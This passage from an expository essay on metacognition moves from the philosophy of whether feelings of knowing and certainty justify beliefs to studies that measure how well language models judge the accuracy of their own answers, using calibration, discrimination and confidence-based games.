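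In 2014 Nicholas Shea and colleagues suggested that the special use of human metacognition is social. Much monitoring serves only the individual, in people and other animals, but people can also tell one another how sure they are. If two hunters disagree about which way a deer went, they can follow the one who is more confident. In 2010 Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of people look for faint targets and discuss their answers when they disagreed. Pairs who saw about equally well did better than their better member alone, but when one partner saw much better than the other, the pair did worse than that partner alone, probably because people's confidence doesn't show how good their eyesight is.

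Monitoring can't have originally been for sharing confidence, because monkeys and rats monitor without discussing theirs. Children also take time to learn to share it. In a study that Proust describes, 20-month-olds asked an adult for help when a choice was too hard for them, but the three-year-olds who had to rate their confidence on a row of faces were bad at it. The proposal does explain why people put their confidence into words, and why it matters that two people's words mean the same thing. As with Koriat's proposal, the speaker needs access to the signal, but the experiments on pairs don't show whether the signal also has to feel like something.

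GY's bets come closest to testing whether monitoring must be felt, because he lost both the experience of seeing and much of his ability to judge his guesses. But the damage to his cortex may also have weakened the signal. Experimenters would need to compare people whose signals are equally strong but whose feelings differ, and the main evidence of those feelings is what people say.

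## Whether epistemic feelings justify the beliefs they accompany

People usually accept an answer that feels right, and the feeling might be the only reason they could give for accepting it. Whether it is a good reason is a separate question from whether the answer is true. Philosophers call a belief justified when a person holds it on good grounds, and a justified belief can still be false, as when a woman trusts a station clock that is slow and misses her train.

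### Beliefs about oneself and beliefs about the world

Someone with a feeling of knowing may conclude "I know this name", a belief about her own memory. Someone whose answer to the bat-and-ball problem feels right may conclude "The ball costs 5 cents", a belief about the world. Epistemic feelings might justify one kind of belief without justifying the other.

According to Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions*, a rule for acting on a feeling, such as trying to remember when one has a feeling of knowing, is good if it leads to successful searches, and a rule for forming beliefs about oneself from a feeling, such as concluding that one can remember, is good if it leads to reliable beliefs. People can follow either rule without the other, as when a traveller in a hurry believes he has forgotten something but doesn't stop to check.

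On this account, the feeling gives a person a prima facie reason for the belief, one that counts unless something outweighs it. This is less secure than the ascent routine, which can hardly go wrong because someone who judges that it is raining already believes it. Someone who starts from a feeling has to interpret it in light of the task and may misinterpret it. Arango-Muñoz counts this possibility of error in favour of his account, because people do make mistakes about their own minds.

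How well a feeling of knowing supports a belief also depends on how much the belief claims. *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error* (Dokic, 2014) points out that someone can take the feeling to mean that she knows the answer or, more cautiously, that she can answer the question. If the cautious belief means only that an answer will come to mind, it can be true when the bolder one is false. Beliefs about the world need more support than either, and philosophers have at least three accounts of how a feeling could provide it.

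### Whether the process is usually right

According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. This would explain why beliefs that come from clear eyesight or a good memory are justified, while beliefs that come from guessing or wishful thinking aren't. On this view, if people mostly reach the truth when they accept answers that feel right, those beliefs are justified. The person doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, which suits epistemic feelings, because people rarely know what produced the feelings.

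According to reliabilism, whether a feeling justifies a belief depends on how accurate the feeling is in that kind of task. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian report that studies of eyewitnesses have often found no positive correlation between confidence and accuracy, whereas studies of general knowledge and visual perception have found one. A reliabilist should therefore trust a feeling of confidence more when answering a general-knowledge question than when giving eyewitness testimony.

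Kourken Michaelian has asked how a similar approach could work for memory. Memory stores some inaccurate information and partly reconstructs events as it retrieves them, so people have to decide whether to accept what comes to mind. He calls this the endorsement problem. He answers that people monitor what they retrieve, and that good monitoring can make beliefs from an imperfect source reliable enough. His account of monitoring draws on research into how people work out whether they saw, imagined or heard about something they remember, and it doesn't involve feelings. If these checks alone made memory beliefs reliable, a feeling of rightness would accompany a justified memory without being what justifies it. But he and Arango-Muñoz think feelings of rightness and error probably also help, as quick assessments of what a person has retrieved.

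### Whether it is enough that something seems true

Michael Huemer, who named phenomenal conservatism in 2001, holds that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some reason to believe it unless she has grounds for doubt. He doesn't require her impression to be reliable.

1. People form nearly all their beliefs, including their philosophical ones, because of how things seem to them.
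2. A belief is justified only if whatever it rests on can justify it.
3. So if seemings couldn't justify anything, nearly all beliefs would be unjustified, including the belief that seemings can't justify anything.

The argument makes it hard to reject seemings altogether, but a critic can agree that some seemings justify beliefs and still exclude those with a bad origin. There is a similar dispute about emotions. Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, discusses the increasingly popular idea that an emotional experience can directly justify a belief about value, as when someone's anger justifies her belief that she has been wronged. She observes that philosophers have done comparatively little to identify what about emotions would give them this power.

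A feeling of rightness resembles a seeming in some ways. It presents a particular answer as correct, and it can persist despite a contrary belief. The answer of 10 cents can still feel right to someone who knows it is wrong, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

Dokic's view of the feelings as bodily experiences suggests the opposite. He notes that people can take the same kind of feeling, produced by fluency, as a sign that a statement is true, an inference is valid or a picture is beautiful. A seeming that the ball costs 5 cents is already about the ball, whereas a sensation that could equally signal beauty has to be interpreted first. Perhaps the feeling helps to cause the seeming. The woman has a faint pleasant sensation, takes it to concern her answer, and the answer then seems correct. In that case the seeming justifies her belief,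 and she can make a mistake when she decides what the sensation is about, as people apparently did when solving an anagram made an unprovable claim seem true.

### Whether the belief could easily have been false

Dokic begins his own account by asking how a feeling of certainty could bear on whether a person is right if it responds to things like fluency and not to what she is thinking. He answers by distinguishing what a mechanism responds to from what it tracks. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, but in an ordinary house it tracks fire, because the two usually go together. Koriat's experiments similarly suggest that the feeling of knowing doesn't respond to the stored answer, yet it usually occurs when the answer is there.

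Dokic proposes that feelings of certainty track safety. A belief is safe if the method that produced it would not easily have produced a false one. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires safety, because a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. His main case is a task in which J. David Smith had people and monkeys classify dot patterns as dense or sparse.

Suppose that a pattern counts as dense if it has at least 1,000 dots, and that a woman can't distinguish patterns that differ by fewer than 50. Shown 1,020 dots, she correctly says "dense", but she would have said the same about 980, so her belief is true but not safe. Shown 1,200 dots, she has a safe belief, because every pattern she could confuse with this one is also dense. Dokic claims that she will normally feel certain only when her belief is safe. If so, the feeling is a sign that she is competent to answer, and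 she can reasonably hold back when she lacks it.

Both patterns look dense to her, so the mechanism that produces the feeling must be separate from the one that classifies the pattern. Dokic suggests that the first mechanism monitors how stable the visual system's response is, but says that how it works is still an open question. He also allows that many safe beliefs come without any feeling of certainty, which would fit the evidence that people are often better at such tasks than they think.

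He calls it plausible that the account extends to conclusions people reach by reasoning, but he doesn't work this out. The ball's price shows one difficulty. Given the puzzle, the ball had to cost 5 cents, so the belief itself could not easily have been false. But the way the woman reached it could have gone differently. If she guessed, she might easily have said 10, whereas if she wrote down the equation, she would probably have got any similar puzzle right. Deciding which puzzles count as similar is harder than deciding which patterns of dots look alike.

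### Certainty as an emotion

Philosophers widely accept that an emotion can justify a belief about value. Fear of a dog, for example, may justify believing that the dog is dangerous. Silva (2022), in *Epistemic Emotions Justified*, points out that philosophers have almost entirely ignored whether epistemic emotions can also justify theoretical beliefs, which concern what is the case rather than what is good or worth doing. She argues that they can, at least for feelings of certainty about the result of reasoning or another mental task. She leaves out feelings about isolated claims, such as "God exists".

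On Silva's account, certainty presents a belief as true, as fear presents a dog as dangerous. She sets four requirements for the property an emotion presents its object as having. For certainty, the person must feel that the belief is true, and feelings of certainty must actually tend to accompany true beliefs. It must also be possible to feel certain of something false, since otherwise nobody could criticise the feeling. Finally, something about the belief other than the feeling must give a reason for being certain of it, as a dog's big teeth and erratic behaviour give a reason to fear it. Silva suggests that this reason is explanatory coherence, roughly how well the belief fits with others and helps to explain things, which people pick up through fluency.

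This last suggestion is the least secure. Fluency is an imperfect sign of coherence, and coherence is an imperfect sign of truth. Topolinski and Reber made people more likely to accept a solution just by showing it sooner, which did not change its coherence. Silva acknowledges that feelings of certainty are less closely tied to truth than fear is to danger. She suggests that they may be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good one's grounds are. A mechanic's certificate for a speedometer is evidence of this kind, because it shows that the readings are trustworthy but not how fast the car is going.

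Emotions might also add nothing to the reasons behind them. Silva (2023), in *Are Emotions Epistemically Redundant?*, calls this the redundancy objection. If a dog's teeth justify fear, they also justify the belief that the dog is dangerous, and the fear is superfluous. The objection works well for a woman who has proved that the ball costs 5 cents and feels sure of it, since her proof is a better reason than her feeling. It is weaker for a mathematician who senses that something is wrong with a proof before she finds the gap. She may be responding to a real flaw, but until she finds it, the feeling is the only evidence she can use.

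### Ordinary problems and trick problems

Reliability depends on the problems people face as well as on the feeling itself. Suppose a man's answers feel right to him in 90 per cent of cases where they are right and 40 per cent of cases where they are wrong. He tries 100 ordinary problems and 100 trick problems, and he cannot tell the two kinds apart.

| | Ordinary problems | Trick problems |
|---|---|---|
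| Right answers | 70 | 20 |
| Right answers that feel right | 63 | 18 |
| Wrong answers that feel right | 12 | 32 |
| Proportion of right answers among those that feel right | 63 / 75 = 84% | 18 / 50 = 36% |

A reliabilist would probably call the man's beliefs justified on the ordinary problems and unjustified on the trick ones, even though nothing in him has changed and the feeling separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both sets. The verdict also depends on how one describes the process. If four in five of the problems he meets are ordinary, then 77 per cent of all the answers that feel right to him are right. One could therefore rate the process behind a single answer to a trick problem at 36 per cent, counting only trick problems, or at 77 per cent, counting all the problems he meets. Reliabilism needs a principled way to choose between these ratings, a difficulty philosophers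 call the generality problem.

According to phenomenal conservatism, the man has some reason to believe his answers in both sets, because each answer seems right to him and he has no grounds for doubt. That is a fair assessment of him as a thinker, and the feeling should raise his confidence in both cases, from 70 to 84 per cent on ordinary problems and from 20 to 36 per cent on trick ones. But someone who knew that the problem was a trick shouldn't believe an answer with a 36 per cent chance of being right, so a feeling can give some reason for a belief without giving enough.

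The example is a bigger problem for Dokic's proposal. Even on ordinary problems, 12 of the 75 answers that feel right are wrong, so not all of these answers can be safe. Dokic deliberately sets such illusory feelings aside. He says in a footnote that it would be more careful to claim that the feeling's function is to track safety, which allows individual feelings to mislead. This claim is consistent with the example, but it means that having the feeling doesn't guarantee that one's belief is safe.

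Dokic imagines a game show where a wrong answer loses twice as much as a right one wins. Suppose a right answer wins £1. A contestant who answered all the ordinary problems would win £70 and lose £60. If he answered only when he felt sure, he would win £63 and lose £24. On the trick problems, answering only when sure would cut his losses from £140 to £46, but he would still do better not to play. He should follow the feeling only if he has some idea which kind of problem he is facing.

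### Statements that people have heard before

Repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated in each session but not for new ones. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process and people take the ease as a sign of truth.

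Hearing a claim again from the same source adds no evidence for it. Wittgenstein gave the example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Yet a reliabilist can defend trusting the feeling of truth that repetition produces. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that fluency, the ease with which a statement is processed, is a reliable cue to truth provided that most of the statements people have met are true. Someone who lives among honest and well-informed people would then be right to trust what sounds familiar. The same habit would mislead her if she moved to a country where the government repeated lies on every channel, even though familiar claims would feel just as true to her there.

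According to phenomenal conservatism, someone to whom a lie seems true because it is familiar has some reason to believe it, as long as she has no grounds for doubt. This may be the right verdict if she has forgotten where she heard the lie and doesn't suspect the broadcaster, but it means that a propagandist can give people reasons to believe his lies simply by repeating them. On Silva's account, someone who realises that she feels certain of an answer only because she has seen it before may lose her justification for believing it, just as someone may lose his justification for fearing a dog when he learns that its erratic behaviour comes from epilepsy. But she has to notice why she feels certain, and people mostly don't.

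The belief fails the safety condition even if the repeated statement happens to be true, because a false one would have seemed just as convincing after the same number of repetitions. This seems the best of the verdicts for someone who relies on familiarity alone. It counts against the feeling in that setting, but does not by itself show that familiarity is a poor guide among honest speakers, who seldom repeat false statements.

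### Feelings that come from prior beliefs

A person's own beliefs can also produce the feeling. Susanna Siegel raises this problem for perception with the example of Jill, who believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When Jill sees Jack, her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes his face to confirm her belief. If seemings always give some reason for belief, Jill now has more reason to think that Jack is angry, even though he looks angry to her only because she already believed it.

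Epistemic feelings are open to the same problem, particularly if insights feel strong because they fit what someone already thinks. Suppose a man is convinced that his business partner is stealing from him, and any explanation of a late invoice feels right to him if it fits that conviction, whether or not it is true. False explanations that fit are then as likely to feel right as true ones that fit, so the feeling should not change his confidence. If it makes him more confident, he is counting his conviction twice.

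Some feelings that depend on prior beliefs can still justify the beliefs they accompany. An experienced doctor's sense that a diagnosis is wrong depends on years of learning, which improve it. Reliabilists can distinguish her from the suspicious partner, because an explanation that fits mostly true beliefs is more likely to be true. Phenomenal conservatives have more difficulty doing so, unless they accept that a seeming can inherit the faults of the belief behind it. How far a person trusts herself may also matter. Bortolan (2024), in *Epistemic emotions and self-trust*, connects this with the epistemic emotions she has. If a student who distrusts herself seldom feels certain even when she is right, her lack of certainty is weak evidence that she is wrong.

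### Learning that a feeling is unreliable

Whether people who learn about these results should ignore their feelings depends on what they have learned. If the man with the two sets of problems learns that he is facing a trick one, he should no longer believe an answer because it feels right, though an answer that feels right is still more likely to be correct than one that doesn't. If he learns instead that wrong answers to these problems feel right as often as right ones do, he should give the feeling no weight. Koriat's misleading questions are closer to the second case, since feelings of knowing on them had a correlation of about zero with recognition.

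Reliabilism has trouble accounting for evidence that a feeling is unreliable. As Magalotti notes in *Emotional unreliability and epistemic defeat* (2024), reliabilists look first at whether a process is actually unreliable, not at whether the person has evidence that it is. Suppose a psychologist mistakenly tells a woman with an excellent sense of rightness that hers is worthless. Her beliefs still come from a reliable process, yet it seems unreasonable for her to hold them as firmly as before. Goldman saw this problem and added a condition. Roughly, a belief isn't justified if the person could have used another reliable process, such as considering the evidence against the belief, that would have led her to give it up.

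Magalotti argues that evidence that a person's emotions are unreliable doesn't always cancel the support they give to her beliefs. Her example is Helena, who knows that she gets angry too easily, for instance at a bus driver who is two minutes late in a snowstorm. Helena has often noticed her department treating men better than women, and she gets angry when it promotes Felix over the better-qualified Joan. Magalotti thinks that Helena may still treat this anger as a reason to believe that the promotion was unfair, because it rests on good reasons that she has noticed. This supports the view that emotions rest on reasons, as beliefs do, over the view that they justify beliefs directly, as perceptions might.

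Magalotti's argument about emotions in general applies only partly to epistemic feelings. A mathematician who worries about every proof may still be entitled to take her unease seriously if, this time, it responds to a real gap in the argument. But a feeling caused by familiar wording or a quick answer isn't based on anything that would count as a reason for the belief. Someone who learns that her feelings usually have such causes has little reason to trust a particular one, unless she can tell that it is different.

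Christopher Hookway, whom Silva quotes, thinks that people don't need to justify their trust in feelings. He argues that as long as they identify with these feelings, they can properly doubt most considerations that challenge them. Silva objects that this dismisses the demand for justification without meeting it, and a conspiracy theorist identifies with his feelings as fully as anyone. Hookway is right that people can't avoid relying on feelings altogether, because checking an answer also ends with a sense that the check is complete. But they can test one feeling by other means. A student can mark a hundred of her answers against a key and count how many of those that felt right were wrong, which requires her to trust only her eyesight and her counting.

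## How well language models judge what they know

A researcher can test a language model the same way as that student, by marking its answers against a key and checking whether it was more confident in the right ones. The test doesn't require the model to feel anything, so the psychologists' measures of discrimination and calibration apply to models too.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gave "Canberra" a probability of 80 per cent and "Sydney" 15 per cent, it would answer "Sydney" about one time in seven. Models learn these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a vast amount of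 text. Developers then usually adjust the model in post-training, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

### Four readings of a model's confidence

The most direct reading is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Like the feeling of rightness, it comes with the answer, but it belongs to a piece of wording and not to a claim. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so that each answer looks doubtful although they name the same man. The model also has no direct access to these figures while it is choosing its words, as Christopher Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. (He is not the Rakefet Ackerman who studied when people stop working on puzzles.)

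Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer, to measure output consistency. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) compares this with Koriat's proposal that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Both apply after an answer has been given. But a person's candidate answers come to mind in one sitting and can influence each other, whereas a model starts each attempt afresh and the researcher counts the answers.

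A third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, before or after it answers. This verbalized confidence corresponds to the ratings people give in experiments. It has an extra weakness, because models learn from human writing how sure people usually sound about a subject and may reproduce that level of confidence.

Finally, researchers can train a predictor on the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. The predictor can run before the model answers, just as a feeling of knowing comes before an answer. But the predictor learns from answers marked right or wrong, so it estimates whether the answer will be right, while a feeling of knowing concerns whether an answer will come to mind at all, correct or not.

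### Whether an answer is true, and whether the model knows

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, used models of four sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They introduced two quantities, one for judgments a model makes after answering a question and one for judgments it makes before answering.

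For the first, P(True), the model answers a question and then classifies its own answer as true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50 per cent. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50 per cent were right much more often than the rest. On questions with short answers, the judgments also improved when the model first saw five of its own attempts, which gave it some of the information a researcher gets by counting repeated answers.

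The second, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates from the question alone. The researchers had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. They then trained the model, with an added output, to predict these labels, once with trivia questions only and once with four kinds of task.

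The two scores below for the largest model are the area under the curve, which measures discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both discrimination and calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for known, 0 for unknown), so lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Task | Area, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | Area, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
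|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that discrimination can carry over to a new task without calibration. A predictor trained only on trivia was very good at ranking the sums by how likely the model was to get them right, but its Brier score was not much better than the score from always giving 50 per cent. On new tasks, its probabilities were mostly too low.

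The predictor's estimates also changed with information in the prompt. It put the model's chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 at 18 per cent, and at 78 per cent when the question followed the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. With maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) most, but misleading hints also raised it somewhat, much as wrong letters strengthened the feeling of knowing in Koriat's students.

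Later work has qualified these findings, partly because nearly all the results come from models that had only been pretrained, and partly because of doubts about what such scores measure.

### High accuracy as apparent self-knowledge

A model that gets 90 per cent of questions right, and always says "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer, will be right about itself 90 per cent of the time without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, show that this affects real comparisons. They put trivia questions to several models and asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer.

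The measure they prefer, d′type2, compares how often a model answers "yes" for questions it gets right with how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. It converts each share into a position on the bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shares are 84.4 and 52.5 per cent, which gives 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95. A score of zero means the model answers "yes" equally often in both cases, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as close to the ceiling. The two "yes" columns below are calculated from the accuracy and error rates they report.

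| Model | Answers right | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Self-judgments that were correct | d′type2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 95.3% | 76.8% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97.0% | 88.4% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84.4% | 52.5% | 81.9% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 35.7% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 62.7% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 51.2% | 70.5% | 31.4% | 69.6% | 1.02 |

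Of the three large models, Gemini 3 Flash has the highest share of correct self-judgments but the lowest discrimination. It answered "yes" to nearly nine in ten of the questions it got wrong, but it got so few wrong that these misjudgments barely lower its share of correct self-judgments.

The last row comes from a training method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the model towards the copies that score best. A copy got two points for a right answer with a "yes", one point for any answer with a "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". Under a rule that rewarded only correct self-judgments, a model could have scored perfectly by always answering wrongly and saying "no". The method raised d′type2 in all five small models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to a range of 0.89–1.02.

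To check whether the models were just recognising familiar wording, Park and colleagues taught one of them facts from invented stories, then trained it to judge its knowledge using ordinary trivia. Its d′type2 on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This gain can't have come from memorised claims about what it knows, but it may have come from familiarity. The researchers had taught the model half of the invented question-and-answer pairs, and it then got about half of the questions right, so a model that answered "yes" to any question it had met before could do fairly well on this test. Reder's participants similarly thought they could retrieve the answer to a sum because the sum was familiar.

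### Knowing which questions are hard for anyone

Even good discrimination can come from knowing about questions in general. Suppose a quiz has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a model gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. It gives a confidence of 90 per cent on every easy question and 30 per cent on every hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties. The area under the curve is therefore

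(1,575 + 375) / 2,400 ≈ 0.81

That is a good score, but anyone who could tell easy trivia from hard trivia could have given the same ratings without knowing anything about this model.

To test whether P(IK) reflected only the general difficulty of a question, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. There were 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, each model's average P(IK) should have been about the same for both groups. A's average was 46 per cent on the questions only A got right and 41 per cent on those only B got right. B's was 48 per cent on the questions only B got right and 41 per cent on those only A got right. So P(IK) carried some information about the particular model, but not much.

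*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found even less self-knowledge in verbalized confidence. A model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. This is compatible with the result from Kadavath and colleagues, who trained their predictors on each model's own record and looked only at questions on which the models differed. A six-point gap on those questions would be hard to see across a whole test, since most models do badly on much the same questions.

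### Calibration and discrimination in current models

Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. A model post-trained on human preferences also looked badly miscalibrated, although a single rescaling of its probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), post-training damaged the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because the systems that score answers during training tend to favour confident ones. When models state their confidence in words or numbers, they are mostly overconfident.

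Discrimination varies more. Steyvers and Peters give the example of GPT-3.5, whose confidence on a multiple-choice test had an area under the curve of 0.778, although the model was overconfident throughout. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that verbalized confidence had essentially no correlation with accuracy before training, and that fine-tuning improved it substantially in all 10 models and on all 5 data sets. Confidence in that study was meant to reflect whether the model knew the answer, which is probably harder to judge than whether an answer it has already given is correct.

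How researchers ask for a confidence rating also matters. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe a study in which more than three-quarters of the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. The survey also collects estimates of metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which ran from about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and from 0.85 to 1.05 for answer probabilities. The two ranges come from different studies of different models, so the difference may not be entirely due to the method, but Steyvers and Peters also report that answer probabilities consistently distinguish right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. A model's stated confidence apparently leaves out some of the information about its accuracy that its answer probabilities contain.

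### Games that require a model to act on its confidence

Christopher Ackerman avoided ratings by borrowing from tests in which monkeys can decline a trial. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. He had already asked each model the same questions, 447 on advanced science and 500 on obscure facts, so he knew which ones it tended to get right.

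Like Hampton with his monkeys, he had to rule out that the models were avoiding questions that merely looked hard, so he removed the statistical effect of features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. The remaining correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Whether a model had been right is a crude sign of how sure it was, so he also measured how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the options. With this measure, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models mostly did better than older ones.

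The models also relied on surface cues, which sometimes misled them. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved the game's aim of scoring higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. But a low score doesn't always mean poor monitoring. OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, just as GY may have bet low because he disliked losing.

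In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to give a different one, without seeing what it said before. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some models did well at one game but not the other, so the sense that one can answer seems to be separate from the sense of what the answer would be, as it is for people in a tip-of-the-tongue state.

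### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released by April 2026. He gave 20 models 524 items, ranging from learning invented words to comparing numbers. On most items, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. His main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn.

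Eight models averaged at least 21 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4 and including GPT-5.4 with 27.9. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 95 per cent of their answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 per cent of its answers, though nearly all were right. Cacioli describes the results of the models that kept nearly all their answers as consistent with monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms. Those results are equally consistent with no monitoring at all, because the test detects monitoring only when a model acts on it.

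In one part of the battery, models had to choose in advance whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing wrong answers, but here it answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time.

Accuracy and the withdrawal score seem nearly unrelated, since Cacioli's own correlation between them is 0.16, although he also says that the rankings by accuracy and by withdrawal are largely inverted. Each model was tested on each item only once, and accurate models give few wrong answers to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 points on the number tasks, but it got only 2 of the 88 items wrong. Withdrawing those two answers and six of the 86 right ones would produce that score. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, the score would have been 43.

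### Models compared with people

Steyvers and Peters cite work by Cash and colleagues in which people and models did the same tasks. Both were overconfident, and both told their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well. Liu and colleagues report that models have sometimes done this better than people, for instance when predicting the results of American football games, but such studies tend to use fewer than 50 questions.

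The clearest difference between people and models is in how they learn from experience. In the work by Cash and colleagues, people who had done badly adjusted their confidence afterwards, but the models struggled to. Steyvers and Peters add that models are worse than people at separating their own view from someone else's when interpreting an uncertain statement. They also note that people judge one another's confidence partly by how long an answer takes, which models are unlikely to do in the same way.

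Ackerman expected people to be better at judging whether they know a fact than whether they can reason their way to an answer. The language models he tested showed no such difference. He hasn't tested people on the same games, so it isn't yet clear whether people and models really differ in this way.

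## What a language model's self-assessment is computed from

To find out whether feelings of knowing come from the stored answer or from cues, psychologists had to vary the questions and watch how people's ratings changed. Researchers can do the same with a language model, and they can also record its internal activity, alter it and see how the answers change. So far the results mostly suggest that a model's self-assessments come from cues, such as how familiar a name is or how much more likely the model is to give one answer than another, whether or not that answer is right.

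### Training models to predict their accuracy

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, by Nicolas Yax, Stefano Palminteri and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, examines what models learn when they are trained to predict how well they will answer. The researchers gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every option and took the probability of the right one as its accuracy. A model that would choose the right option seven times in ten has an accuracy of 0.7 on that question.

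Before training, the models' stated chances of success had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a predictor that used the copy's internal activity, to estimate the original model's accuracy. On topics left out of this training, the resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

Training may not account for the whole rise, because the first figure comes from numbers in the models' output and the second from a predictor that used their activity as input. The team had no comparable baseline, since an untrained predictor gives arbitrary numbers. The fine-tuned copies also lost the ability to answer questions, so each was specialised for judging the original model and could not assess its own work as it answered.

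### When accuracy and output consistency differ

A model that does well at a task consistently chooses right answers, so consistency is usually a good sign. It becomes a bad one when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Yax and colleagues calculate output consistency from entropy (H), a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log M, when M options share the probability equally:

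output consistency = 1 − H / log M

Suppose a model facing four options puts 97 per cent on a wrong one and 1 per cent on each of the others, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.97 × ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.030 + 0.138 ≈ 0.168

output consistency ≈ 1 − 0.168 / 1.386 ≈ 0.88

Output consistency does not depend on which option is right, so it would be the same for a model that put the 97 per cent on the right option.

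| How the model divides its probability | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other option | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50% on the right option, 50% on one wrong option | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other option | 0.01 | 0.88 |

On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model firmly preferred a wrong option. It also never fell below 25 per cent, chance level, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). Most of the other models showed the same contrast, with the science questions resembling the medical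 ones.

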